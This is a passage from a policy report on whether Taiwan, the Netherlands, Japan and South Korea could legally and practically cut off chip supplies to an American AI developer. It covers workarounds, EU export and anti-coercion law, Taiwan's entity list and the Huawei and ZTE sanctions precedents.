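Anthropic's plans will probably make it easier to single out. It wants its own data centres and chips partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its competitors as well as its suppliers. A custom chip would make it less dependent on them, but a foundry could refuse to make it. If Samsung both manufactured the chip and supplied its memory, the South Korean government could cut off both with orders to one company. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are already pursuing custom chips too, according to *Samsung eyes marquee AI win as Anthropic explores custom chip beyond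 Nvidia* (Li, 2026).

A measure against Google might hurt Anthropic first, because Google decides who bears a shortage of its TPUs. Google would be a good target by the ratio of losses if everyone's supply fell by the same percentage. If outside customers used 40 percent of the TPUs, they would then lose only about 0.7 units for each unit that Google lost. But Google could keep the remaining TPUs for its own researchers and leave the shortage to its customers. Even without a foreign threat, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

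### How a company could replace the lost chips

The obvious response for a company that loses its chip supply is to rent more compute. Suppose the company expected 100 units of compute next year, 30 from its own chips and 70 from cloud companies. If a foundry refused to make its chips, it would lose the 30 units. If it could rent another 20, it would lose only 10, and most of the pressure to comply would disappear.

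Anthropic's deals with SpaceX indicate how fast a rich developer can find new capacity. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, on Nvidia processors that SpaceX owns. SpaceX made these deals even though it also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models and competes with Anthropic. A developer under threat might find it harder to get capacity, since its suppliers would worry about becoming targets themselves.

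Memory for 2027 is sold out and TSMC's advanced lines are full, so extra compute for the target company would mostly have to come from other users. The company could outbid a university or a start-up, but would struggle to outbid Google for Google's own chips. Even a refusal aimed at one company's orders would therefore raise prices for everyone who rents compute.

Partners could also buy chips on the target company's behalf. Anthropic's partners have strong financial reasons to keep it supplied. Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of rent for the equipment it leases to Anthropic. The 9 percent interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, and Broadcom might never be paid if a cut-off ruined Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and use its models, but they also compete with it, so some might help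 only in return for a larger stake or a higher price.

Companies cut off from chips have also used resellers and smugglers, and the most evidence of this comes from China. In a 2025 CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers leave few records. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, so the median would be enough for a large training run if one buyer had all the chips. In practice, many buyers shared them.

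The estimate also predates January 2026, when the US government began licensing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading processor. Tang and Tran cite researchers who think the new policy would allow Chinese companies to buy nearly a million H200s, which would leave less reason to smuggle them.

Chinese buyers have to smuggle chips across a border that the US government is watching, whereas an American developer cut off by a foreign state could buy them within the United States without breaking any American law. That state should therefore expect that a determined developer could replace a larger share of its lost chips than Chinese buyers have through smuggling.

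### Chips from American plants

Plants in the United States offer another way round a Taiwanese cut-off. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors made at TSMC's plant in Arizona. Taiwanese export licensing would not apply to a chip that never left the United States. Taiwan would have to order TSMC's head office to withhold the chip, and the US government could order the Arizona plant to supply it.

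However, the finished wafers still had to be made into accelerators, and at the time TSMC did the advanced packaging for these processors in Taiwan. The processors also needed high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea, and the Arizona plant depends on ASML's machines and Japanese materials. So production in Arizona weakens Taiwan's leverage, and packaging there would weaken it further, but neither does much to reduce Dutch, Japanese or South Korean leverage.

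Memory is a partial exception, because a chokepoint that works well against a country may fail against a single company that needs much less. Micron, which is American, has only 18 percent of the high-bandwidth memory market. That is far too little to replace SK Hynix and Samsung for the whole country, but it could be enough for one company. If the target company needed 5 percent of the world's supply, Micron would make more than three times that amount and could in principle serve the target ahead of its other customers. Micron also has plants in Japan and Taiwan, so those governments have some power over it, but South Korea does not.

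### Conditions on resale and remote access

A supplier state could close these routes only by controlling what happens to chips after the first sale. Taiwan could require Nvidia to promise, before TSMC ships it any processors, not to sell them to the target company or to anyone who would rent them to it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to make a similar promise about the chips they design themselves.

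The US government already sets conditions of this sort. Its licences for H200 sales to China require the seller to identify the eventual users, disclose who is likely to use the chips remotely, restrict resale, and prevent outsiders from using the chips remotely without authorisation. Tang and Tran doubt that American officials can enforce all these conditions in China, where companies can redirect chips after delivery or hide behind shell companies.

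American rules on remote access are weaker where no such licence applies. A Chinese company that may not import an advanced processor can rent one in another country, and some have used intermediaries to hide who was renting. The Remote Access Security Act would extend US export controls to cloud computing. By February 2026, the House of Representatives had passed the bill, but it was not yet law. The bill is meant to restrict foreign users, so a supplier state that wanted to stop an American developer from renting servers in Virginia would have to write its own rule.

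Taiwan would have one advantage over the US government in doing so. The experts Tang and Tran consulted thought it quite feasible for a country to attach conditions to chips it exports, but more complicated to regulate the remote use of chips that stay at home. A processor shipped from a Taiwanese plant to a data centre in Virginia is an export for Taiwan, while for the US government it is a chip at home.

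Checking compliance would be harder. Nvidia has developed software that can detect which country certain chips are in, though it says the software cannot disable them. But the target company and its competitors may be using chips in the same building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could count chips and install cameras to make sure that none left a data centre. This too would show where the chips were but not who was using them. To find that out, inspectors would need the cloud company's customer records or some way of checking the work itself. The paper discusses re-running part of a declared job to see whether the results match, which would require a data centre that both sides trusted. The US government would have to let foreign inspectors in for any of these inspections.

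A developer could also split a large job among several clusters, the groups of linked processors on which models run. Tang and Tran's experts considered a job split among ten. To catch it, a regulator might have to set its reporting threshold ten times lower, which would put many more innocent customers under surveillance.

These problems matter less if the supplier state only wants to stop large-scale evasion. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A leading developer needs so much of it that its main cloud providers are usually public knowledge, and Anthropic's are listed in a prospectus. The supplier state would probably know which cloud companies were serving the target company, but it would still have to find a way to make them stop.

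### Secondary sanctions on larger firms

The supplier state's only real threat against a cloud company would be to cut off that company's own chip supply. This would be a secondary sanction, and it would hit firms far larger than the one the state wanted to influence.

In theory, a threat to cut off a cloud company's chips unless it drops the target company looks strong. Suppose the cloud company rents 10 percent of its chips to the target, and that dropping the target would cost it 10 percent of its revenue while losing its whole chip supply would cost it all of its revenue. If it trusted the supplier state to leave it alone once it complied, it should drop the target as soon as it saw more than a 10 percent chance of being cut off. Foreign banks that obey American secondary sanctions make a similar calculation.

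But the supplier state would have to be willing to carry out the threat despite the collateral ratio. To take away the 10 percent of chips that the target company was renting, it would also have to take away the other 90 percent, so others would again lose nine units for each unit the target company lost. TSMC would lose one of its biggest customers, and so would Nvidia. A cloud company facing such a loss would ask the US government for help, and the hospitals, banks and government departments that use its servers would have reason to do the same.

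The cloud companies might also have more to lose by complying than a bank that drops a minor client. Anthropic's commitments to its four largest cloud suppliers average nearly $100 billion each, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would damage their investments by cutting it off. One company's compliance alone would achieve little. If Amazon complied and Microsoft did not, Microsoft could offer the target company its spare servers, and the supplier state would have to decide whether to cut off Microsoft's chip supply too.

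## Whether supplier states may legally name one company

Taiwan can order TSMC to refuse to make chips for OpenAI only if a law gives one of its ministries that power, and the Dutch government needs a legal basis for attaching conditions to ASML's export licences. A government can legally single out a company by putting it on a public list, so that exporters need a licence to supply it, or by refusing key licences case by case without listing the company.

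The fullest comparison of these powers is *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, published in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It sorts export controls into four kinds: those on listed goods, named recipients, particular uses, and services such as technical support. Every ally it examined could control advanced chips and chipmaking machines as goods, but had much weaker powers over named recipients than the United States has. CSIS was studying whether the allies could follow US policy against China, so it did not consider whether they could act against an American company.

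A supplier state that wanted to name one company would have to rely on its own law or, for the Netherlands, on EU law, because international agreements would not help. The allies built their export controls around arrangements meant to stop the spread of weapons, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a common list of sensitive goods. Adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The arrangement's founding document also rules out controls directed against any state or group of states.

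### Dutch export licences

Dutch export controls operate under an EU law, Regulation 2021/821, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces. Goods on the regulation's main list, Annex I, need a licence to leave the EU. Article 9 lets a member state control other goods on its own, but only for reasons of public security or human rights. Trade policy otherwise belongs to the EU, so a Dutch minister would have no authority to restrict exports just to gain bargaining power.

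The Netherlands used Article 9 in June 2023, after negotiations with Washington, to control the more advanced DUV machines. The Staatscourant, the government gazette, published the order as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). Exporters must apply to the head of the customs service and name the machine's recipient and end user. The trade minister grants the licence, can attach conditions and can later withdraw it for reasons of foreign and security policy. Officials expected 24 applications at first and about 20 a year after that, few enough to consider individually. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that the cabinet would decide on each one separately.

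EU countries can refuse export licences for sales to one company without putting it on a list. The EU regulation tells officials to consider foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk that someone will divert the goods, and they may refuse, suspend or revoke a licence. CSIS concluded that EU countries have no end-user restrictions and must use sanctions law to act against a named company, which is correct about lists but understates these licensing powers. If ASML sold machines directly to AI companies, a few refusals would have the same effect as a list and attract less attention.

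But the end user on ASML's application is a chipmaker such as TSMC or Samsung, so a refusal aimed at OpenAI would legally be a refusal to TSMC. To single out OpenAI, the minister would have to license the machine on condition that TSMC did not use it to print OpenAI's designs. According to the order's explanatory note, conditions are expected mainly where officials need more assurance that a machine will reach its declared destination and the recipient will use it properly. A condition about TSMC's customers would go well beyond that, although the order does not expressly forbid it.

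ASML could challenge such a condition in court. Dutch administrative law forbids officials to use a power for any purpose other than the one it was granted for, so the minister would have to show that the condition protected public security. In the explanatory note, public security is a broad term that includes international peace and stability and the long-term interests of the Netherlands and its allies. The minister might well win by showing that a model would help terrorists make a biological weapon, but would have a weaker case if the aim were only to get the AI company to accept inspectors.

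A refusal aimed at one American company would also be hard to reconcile with the Netherlands' stated policy, even if the licensing rule still applied to everyone. When the Dutch government announced the 2023 order in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), it called the measure "country-neutral", like its export control policy in general.

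The Dutch government has much less control over repairs to machines already in use than over the supply of replacement parts. The order covers specially designed parts, so ASML needs a licence to send them abroad. But the regulation restricts technical assistance, such as fitting these parts, mainly where it might serve weapons programmes or certain military uses. It also exempts assistance in a group of close partner countries that includes the United States, and the minimum work needed to run and repair machines already licensed for export.

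The power to refuse may also be weaker for machines going to American plants. Exporters can send many Annex I goods to the same close partners under a general EU authorisation, without applying for each shipment. If the authorisation covers a machine bound for Arizona, the minister has no application to refuse. The minister may bar an exporter from using the authorisation, but only if there is reasonable suspicion that the exporter cannot comply with the rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can remove a country from the authorisation, but that would affect every buyer in that country.

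More of ASML's products now fall under Annex I, the EU's control list. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) records that the EU added many of the machines on the Dutch list to Annex I from 15 November 2025. Others stayed on the Dutch list, including DUV machines that align layers less precisely, to between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. Dutch officials still decide on individual licences for both groups.

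The Dutch government could act quickly. Its 2023 order took effect about two months after publication, but the September 2024 amendment that extended it, the Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), took effect the day after publication. The government could refuse a licence for a machine already under control without issuing a new order.

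### European sanctions and private companies

EU sanctions law allows the EU to name a company, freeze its assets and forbid Europeans to supply it with money or goods. All 27 member governments have to agree, so one government with close ties to Washington could block the listing. The company would also have to meet the criteria of a sanctions programme, such as those for cyberattacks or human rights abuses. Training a dangerous model meets neither set of criteria unless someone uses the model for a cyberattack or human rights abuse and the company is involved. Creating a new programme would also require unanimity.

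Even a successful listing might not reduce the company's chip supply by much. It would bind ASML, but ASML sells nothing to AI developers. European officials could argue that a machine sold to TSMC indirectly supplies OpenAI, but a court might find that connection too remote, since the same machine also indirectly supplies Apple and every other TSMC customer. The listing would do more harm to the company's sales and bank accounts in Europe.

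The other EU tool is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets the EU retaliate when a foreign government uses trade or investment to force a political decision on it. Using it requires only a qualified majority of member governments, meaning at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) lists export restrictions among the possible responses, even on goods already under export control, so in principle it could cover ASML's machines.

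However, a dispute with an AI company would rarely meet the EU's three-part definition of coercion. A country outside the EU must apply or threaten a measure affecting trade or investment. It must do so to obtain or prevent a particular act by the EU or a member state, and the pressure must interfere with a legitimate sovereign choice.

An American company that trains a model European governments consider dangerous is not engaging in coercion, because it is not trying to change any European decision. If the company stopped selling its models in Europe until the EU repealed a law on AI, it would be using trade to obtain a political decision, but the instrument would still not apply, because it covers only measures attributable to a foreign state under international law. A private company's conduct is attributable to a state only in special circumstances, such as when the company acts on the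 state's instructions or the state adopts the conduct as its own. It would not normally be enough for the state to license the company or decline to restrain it.

The answer changes if the US government orders the company to withhold its models until Europe repeals the law, because that would be a state measure affecting trade and tied to a political demand. A threat of tariffs on European goods to protect the company from the same law would also qualify. In both cases, though, the EU would be responding mainly to the United States, not to the company's own conduct.

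The EU could still direct part of its response at the company. It may name a company linked to the coercing government, for instance one that the government majority-owns or that acts under the government's direction. A developer that carried out the order to withhold models might meet that test, but one that merely benefited from the tariff threat probably would not. The Commission can also design a general measure to affect particular sectors or operators, which gives it some room to target a company without naming it.

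Even then, chips would be an awkward choice. Most American AI processors are made in Taiwan, so withholding ASML's machines from foundries there would punish Taiwan, which had done nothing to the EU. Restrictions on services, intellectual property or public contracts would affect an American AI developer more directly.

The procedure is also slow. The Commission's examination should normally take no more than four months, and the Council, where member governments vote, normally has up to ten weeks to decide whether coercion exists. The Commission may then take up to six months to assess whether a response is justified, and the response can start up to three months after its adoption. Together, these periods total about 15 months. The law allows the EU to move faster, but some periods can also run longer.

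The same definition may help a supplier state defend its own threat. The regulation's explanation of international law describes coercion as pressure on another country to do something it is free to refuse. If Taiwan demanded only that an AI company halt a training run, it could argue that it was not coercing the United States. The argument would fail if Taiwan demanded something that only the US government could grant, such as access for foreign inspectors. American officials might reject the argument in either case, since an EU regulation does not bind them.

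### The Greenland dispute

The EU did not use the instrument even in a clear case of pressure by a state. On 17 January 2026, US President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had sent troops to Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark. Six of the countries, including the Netherlands, were EU members. The tariffs would start at 10 percent on 1 February, rise to 25 percent on 1 June, and stay until the United States had bought Greenland.

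Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, called the threat about as clear a case of economic coercion as one could find and urged the EU to start the procedure. It argued that just opening a case would show unity, while failing to act would suggest that the EU could never respond to coercion together, or that it judged coercion differently depending on who was responsible.

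France wanted to use the instrument but could not find a majority. Kohut, Maślanka and Menkiszak (2026) reported in *Trump escalates dispute over Greenland by targeting European allies with tariffs* that the Commission and the other large member states treated it mainly as leverage in negotiations. They added that many European countries' dependence on the United States for security and energy limited how far the EU could go. Trump dropped the tariff threat on 21 January, after talks with NATO's secretary general.

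The dispute ended within days, so it is weak evidence of what the EU would have done if the tariffs had taken effect. Still, European governments' first reaction was to avoid a confrontation with Washington, even when a member state's territory was at stake. They would have less reason to risk one over a single company's training run.

A longer record suggests that the voting rule makes this hesitation worse. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 Global Trade Policy Observatory paper by Lukas Schaupp and colleagues, covers 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The countries directly hit or especially exposed never made up a qualified majority. The broadest case involved seven countries, and 12 of the 27 member states did not appear in the data. Unaffected countries can still vote for a response out of solidarity, so the figures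 do not prove that a majority was impossible. But in every case, a majority would have needed votes from governments that had little to gain directly and might themselves face retaliation.

Schaupp would let the Commission decide whether coercion had taken place and leave the member states in control of any retaliation. In the same month, he and Dimitri Zurstrassen argued that Europe already had the tool it needed against coercion. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) wrote in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the real constraint was political. France and Germany have called for a separate, faster instrument. A quicker procedure would help against foreign governments, but Schaupp's reform would not let the EU use the existing instrument to punish private companies.

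The Anti-Coercion Instrument might be more useful to the Netherlands after a dispute had begun. If the Dutch government withheld machines on public security grounds and the United States responded with tariffs to make it stop, the EU could treat those tariffs as coercion, provided a majority was willing to do so.

### Taiwan's list of named recipients

Taiwan's Strategic High-Tech Commodities Entity List is the closest equivalent to the American Entity List. The Ministry of Economic Affairs maintains it through its International Trade Administration and can add companies without any other government's consent. On 15 June 2025, it added 601 entities, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) put the new total at 10,844. AP reported that the additions also included the Taliban and al-Qaeda.

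A Taiwanese company needs a licence before it exports strategic goods to anyone on the list. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs updated strategic high technology goods* describes how customs inspectors enforce the rule and block unlicensed shipments. The additions to the list made part of the CSIS comparison out of date. At the start of 2025, CSIS knew of no ally that had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI or semiconductor companies, but within months Taiwan had placed them on two of the largest.

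The listing is a weaker precedent for a cut-off than it looks, because Taiwan had little trade left to lose by then and had US support. TSMC had stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, after the United States tightened its own rules. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) relayed local reporting that other Taiwanese suppliers had also pulled back before the listing and expected it to have little effect. In November 2024, US officials had ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers.

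The stated grounds would also be hard to apply to an American AI company. The ministry cited national security and the spread of weapons, and said that its updates mainly followed the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries. The United States can veto a Security Council listing. It is also Taiwan's main arms supplier and presumably one of those friendly countries. If the United States opposed the measure, Taiwan would have to make its own case against the company and defend it to the US government.

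The word "mainly" leaves the ministry some room to do that, and the published grounds do not exempt companies from friendly countries. A listing would also suit a conditional threat, because exports to a listed company would need a licence but would not be automatically banned. The ministry could list OpenAI, keep approving shipments until a deadline, and refuse them only if the company had not complied.

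A listing of OpenAI could cover its Jalapeño chips if the licence application had to name the final user as well as Broadcom, the immediate buyer. An application for standard Nvidia processors might truthfully name a server maker or a cloud company, and the ministry would then have no reason to refuse it under the listing.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. In 2023, its government used this law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, without waiting for parliament to pass a new one. It announced its plans in March and began enforcement in July. According to a Reuters report that CSIS cites, Japanese officials did not intend to refuse applications by default, whereas American officials generally do so for controlled chips bound for China.

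If Japan required licences for photoresist or wafers, its officials could approve or refuse each shipment to TSMC. But like their Dutch counterparts, they would have trouble separating one AI company from TSMC's other customers. Japan has a list of named end users, but CSIS found that it contained only entities involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, so an AI company would not belong on it merely because its next model might be dangerous.

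Japan could impose export controls on a company's home country even if that country were an ally. In July 2019, Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners and required individual licences for several chemicals used in chipmaking. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis that found Japanese firms moved production of those chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan has no equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. If Japan restricted photoresist exports to Taiwan, a manufacturer with a suitable plant in Taiwan might also be able to move production there.

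South Korea can also restrict named end users, but CSIS judged this power narrower than the American one. Its government has acted on broader grounds under another law, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. According to an industry report quoted by CSIS, South Korea has used the act many times to stop companies from transferring technology to China when a transfer might harm Korean competitiveness, even without a link to weapons. But the act protects know-how, and selling finished memory to an American customer does not normally reveal how to make it, so the act is a poor basis for withholding high-bandwidth memory.

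The United States has in some respects claimed more power over Korean memory chips than South Korea has used. In December 2024, it extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory that Korean companies sell to China from South Korea. CSIS thought that South Korea might later obtain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. Those controls would cover sales to China, so a minister who wanted to act against an American developer would still need a separate legal ground.

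### Whether dangerous AI counts as a weapons risk

A supplier state without broader powers could try to apply the weapons rules to an AI company. There is some precedent for reading those rules broadly. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department told Americans that they needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the work involved no American goods. It reasoned that such support could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. CSIS reports that the allies do not share this view of chip production.

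An AI model could have a closer connection with weapons. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the Japanese or South Korean government could argue that its export controls should keep chips or materials from the developer. But a developer that trains a general model and tries to block misuse is not making a biological weapon. The EU's rules on weapons-related uses present the same difficulty because they depend on whether the exported goods may be intended for use in connection with such a weapon, and a lithography machine bound for TSMC is several steps removed from that use.

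The argument would be weaker still if the supplier state feared that people might lose control of a very capable model, or wanted a company to publish its safety tests. Those concerns might be serious, but they do not resemble the chemical, nuclear or missile programmes that the rules were meant to stop. The Dutch public security ground is easier to extend to them because it does not require a link to a particular type of weapon.

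### American and Chinese law by comparison

American officials have much more discretion. They can put a company on the Entity List for activities contrary to national security or foreign policy interests, without showing that it makes weapons. They can also combine the listing with the Foreign Direct Product Rule to restrict foreign-made goods. According to CSIS, the December 2024 version of the rule for chipmaking equipment treats chips made with American machines as American, which in effect covers every chip in the world.

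China has gained similar powers through at least five economic security laws since 2020. Its Export Control Law allows restrictions on uses that might endanger "national security or national interests", which it leaves largely undefined. In October 2024, China added rules for a list of named recipients much like the American one. It also has an Unreliable Entities List for targeting particular companies, and it has already sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker.

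The four supplier states could pass broader laws too, but a public debate about them would warn the target company and its host state. Delay also gives buyers time to stock up. While the Netherlands and Japan prepared their 2023 controls, Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose to $5 billion in June and July, from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the imports came from those two countries, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites for these figures.

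The legal options differ most in how directly they reach an AI developer:

| Legal route | Who decides | Main grounds | Speed | Fit to an American AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch licence refusal or condition | Dutch trade minister | Public security, human rights, foreign policy | Fast for goods already under control | Weak: the licence names the foundry, and a condition about its customers invites a court challenge |
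| EU sanctions | All 27 EU governments | Criteria of a sanctions programme | Depends on unanimity | Can name the company, but ASML does not supply it |
| EU Anti-Coercion Instrument | Commission, after a qualified majority vote | Coercion by a foreign state | Up to about 15 months under the normal limits | Very weak unless the US government is behind the conduct |
| Taiwanese Entity List | Ministry of Economic Affairs | National security, spread of weapons | Fast: the ministry updates the list itself | Best of the routes, especially for custom chips, but without a UN or American listing to follow |
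| Japanese goods controls | Japanese government | International peace and security | About four months in 2023 | Weak: they affect the foundry's other customers too |
| Japanese end-user list | Japanese government | Weapons of mass destruction, certain military uses | No comparable case | Poor without a link to weapons |
| South Korean end-user controls | South Korean government | Narrower than the American grounds | No comparable case | Uncertain: memory for custom chips is traceable, but the legal ground is doubtful |

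## Huawei and ZTE: what denial did to one company

The United States has twice used its export controls against a single large company, each time a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, with almost opposite results. ZTE accepted American terms in less than eight weeks in 2018. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and Huawei lost most of its smartphone sales, but more than seven years later it was still designing AI chips despite the controls.

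### How ZTE gave in

ZTE had sold equipment with American parts to Iran and North Korea. When ZTE settled the case in March 2017, the US Commerce Department held back its harshest penalty, a denial order, on condition that ZTE kept its promises, which included disciplining the employees responsible. ZTE gave them bonuses instead, according to the American law firm Thompson Hine (2018). The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), found out and activated the order on 15 April 2018.

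The order barred ZTE from taking part, even indirectly, in any deal involving goods, software or technology subject to American export rules, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Signs New Agreement with ZTE Lifting Denial Order* (2018) explains. It covered even off-the-shelf components. *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), from the law firm Wiley, describes the order as a threat to ZTE's survival. In early May, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations.

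ZTE and the Commerce Department reached a new settlement in early June. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, ZTE had 60 days to pay $1 billion and 90 days to place another $400 million in escrow at an American bank. *Commerce Department, ZTE Agree to $1.4B Settlement to Pause Ban* (Crews, 2018) reports that ZTE also had to replace its whole board and senior management and accept a suspended ten-year denial order. Fortune's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018) quotes Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross as saying in an interview, "We still retain the power to shut them down again." The department lifted the ban on 13 July, 89 days after it began and shortly after ZTE made the escrow deposit.

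ZTE gave in so fast mainly because it could not otherwise stay in business. Its phones ran largely on processors from Qualcomm, an American company, and its network equipment also needed American chips. The $1.4 billion settlement was cheap by comparison, at about 8 percent of ZTE's 2017 revenue of roughly $17 billion. In the model where a company complies when (p − r) × L > C, L was close to the value of the whole company, and ZTE no longer had to guess p because the ban had already started.

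The settlement also reduced r, the risk that ZTE would comply and still be cut off. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Settlement Agreement*, the US government agreed to end the denial order once ZTE had paid the $1 billion and met the escrow requirements. Congress could still have restored the ban. The Senate passed a defence bill that would have done so, but the final law left that provision out.

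China's government helped make a deal possible. On 13 May, US President Donald Trump announced that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. Xi's involvement makes it hard to tell how much the deal reflected ZTE's own weakness and how much it reflected the trade talks then under way. Even with his help, ZTE had to accept severe terms.

The terms required ZTE to pay for a compliance team that BIS selected and that would report to BIS for ten years. This offers some encouragement to a supplier state that wants inspectors inside an AI company, but ZTE let a foreign government's monitors in because it expected to go out of business otherwise. ZTE had also admitted breaking American law a year earlier, which made the demand harder to dispute than one about a dangerous model would be.

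### Why the first Huawei ban leaked

The United States added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019. Prosecutors had accused Huawei of deceiving banks about its business in Iran, and officials also worried that China could spy through Huawei's network equipment.

The ban did not stop all chip sales to Huawei because it covered only goods shipped from the United States and foreign goods whose American content exceeded 25 percent of their value. The processors that Huawei designed and TSMC made in Taiwan fell below that limit, even though TSMC used American machines to make them. TSMC therefore kept supplying Huawei for another 16 months. Some American chipmakers also resumed sales after finding that the rules did not cover products from their overseas plants.

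Huawei used the time to stock up. According to its annual reports, its inventories grew from about 97 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to 167 billion a year later.

In May 2020, the US government rewrote the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cover Huawei-designed chips made anywhere in the world with American tools or software. Foundries had 120 days to finish orders already in production. Huawei could still buy standard processors designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, so in August the government extended the rule to any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September.

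ZTE had no such interval because it bought its most important chips from American companies, and BIS could stop those sales with one order. Huawei designed its own chips and used a foundry outside American territory. Taiwan could stop TSMC from serving an AI developer without a rule like the FDPR, but it would lose much of its advantage if it began with a partial measure and spent a year closing the gaps.

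### The fall and recovery of Huawei's sales

American commentators expected the sanctions to finish Huawei. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls, collects some of the verdicts, including a "lethal blow" that had left the company "crippled" and "decimated". Huawei's annual reports show a severe fall in 2021, followed by a recovery:

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change | Huawei's chip supply |
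|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19% | Entity List in May, but TSMC continues |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +4% | TSMC stops in September |
| 2021 | 636.8 | −29% | Phones depend on stockpiled chips |
| 2022 | 642.3 | +1% | SMIC sells its first 7-nanometre chips |
| 2023 | 704.2 | +10% | Huawei sells a phone with an SMIC-made 7-nanometre processor |
| 2024 | 862.1 | +22% | SMIC-made chips, and TSMC-made ones obtained through an intermediary |

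Huawei's smartphone business fell much further than its total revenue. The company shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and 189 million in 2020, but only about 35 million in 2021. In 2024 it shipped about 46 million in mainland China, according to Canalys, a market tracker. Network equipment and other businesses sustained the company.

Part of the fall in 2021 was business that moved to another company. In November 2020, Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of dealers and a company backed by the Shenzhen city government. Under its new owners, Honor could buy American chips again. An AI developer under threat might likewise sell or spin off a division to keep it supplied, and a friendly government could help finance the purchase.

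### SMIC's workaround

After losing TSMC, Huawei turned to SMIC, which had no EUV machines because the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. SMIC instead used older immersion DUV machines, which print through a layer of water to sharpen the image. These machines couldn't print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC split the most demanding layers of each chip across several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning.

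According to *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 American Enterprise Institute paper by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, SMIC has to double or quadruple about a dozen of the more than 80 lithography steps in making a modern 7-nanometre chip. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that each wafer therefore takes one and a half to two times as much machine time as it would at TSMC. The extra exposures also cause more defects. SMIC's 5-nanometre process is thought to cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, and its yield, the share of chips that work, may be as low as 20 percent.

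If the extra cost is per wafer, the low yield makes each working chip far more expensive. If SMIC's wafer costs 1.45 times as much as TSMC's, and 20 percent of SMIC's chips work compared with 80 percent of TSMC's, each working chip would cost SMIC 1.45 × 4 = 5.8 times as much. The 80 percent is an assumption, but no ordinary foundry could stay in business if its costs were anywhere near that much higher than a competitor's.

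The Chinese government carried much of this burden. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the state's support for Huawei at $30 billion in a single year. It also estimates that Huawei's own network of chip plants would buy $7.3 billion of foreign manufacturing equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

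Much of the equipment came from states allied with the United States. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 129 relevant immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2024. The Netherlands and Japan had restricted some products but not copied the Entity List, so their exporters could still supply many plants that worked with Huawei.

In August 2023, almost three years after TSMC stopped shipping to it, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimates SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei AI processor, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar chips.

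### Huawei's AI chips in 2026

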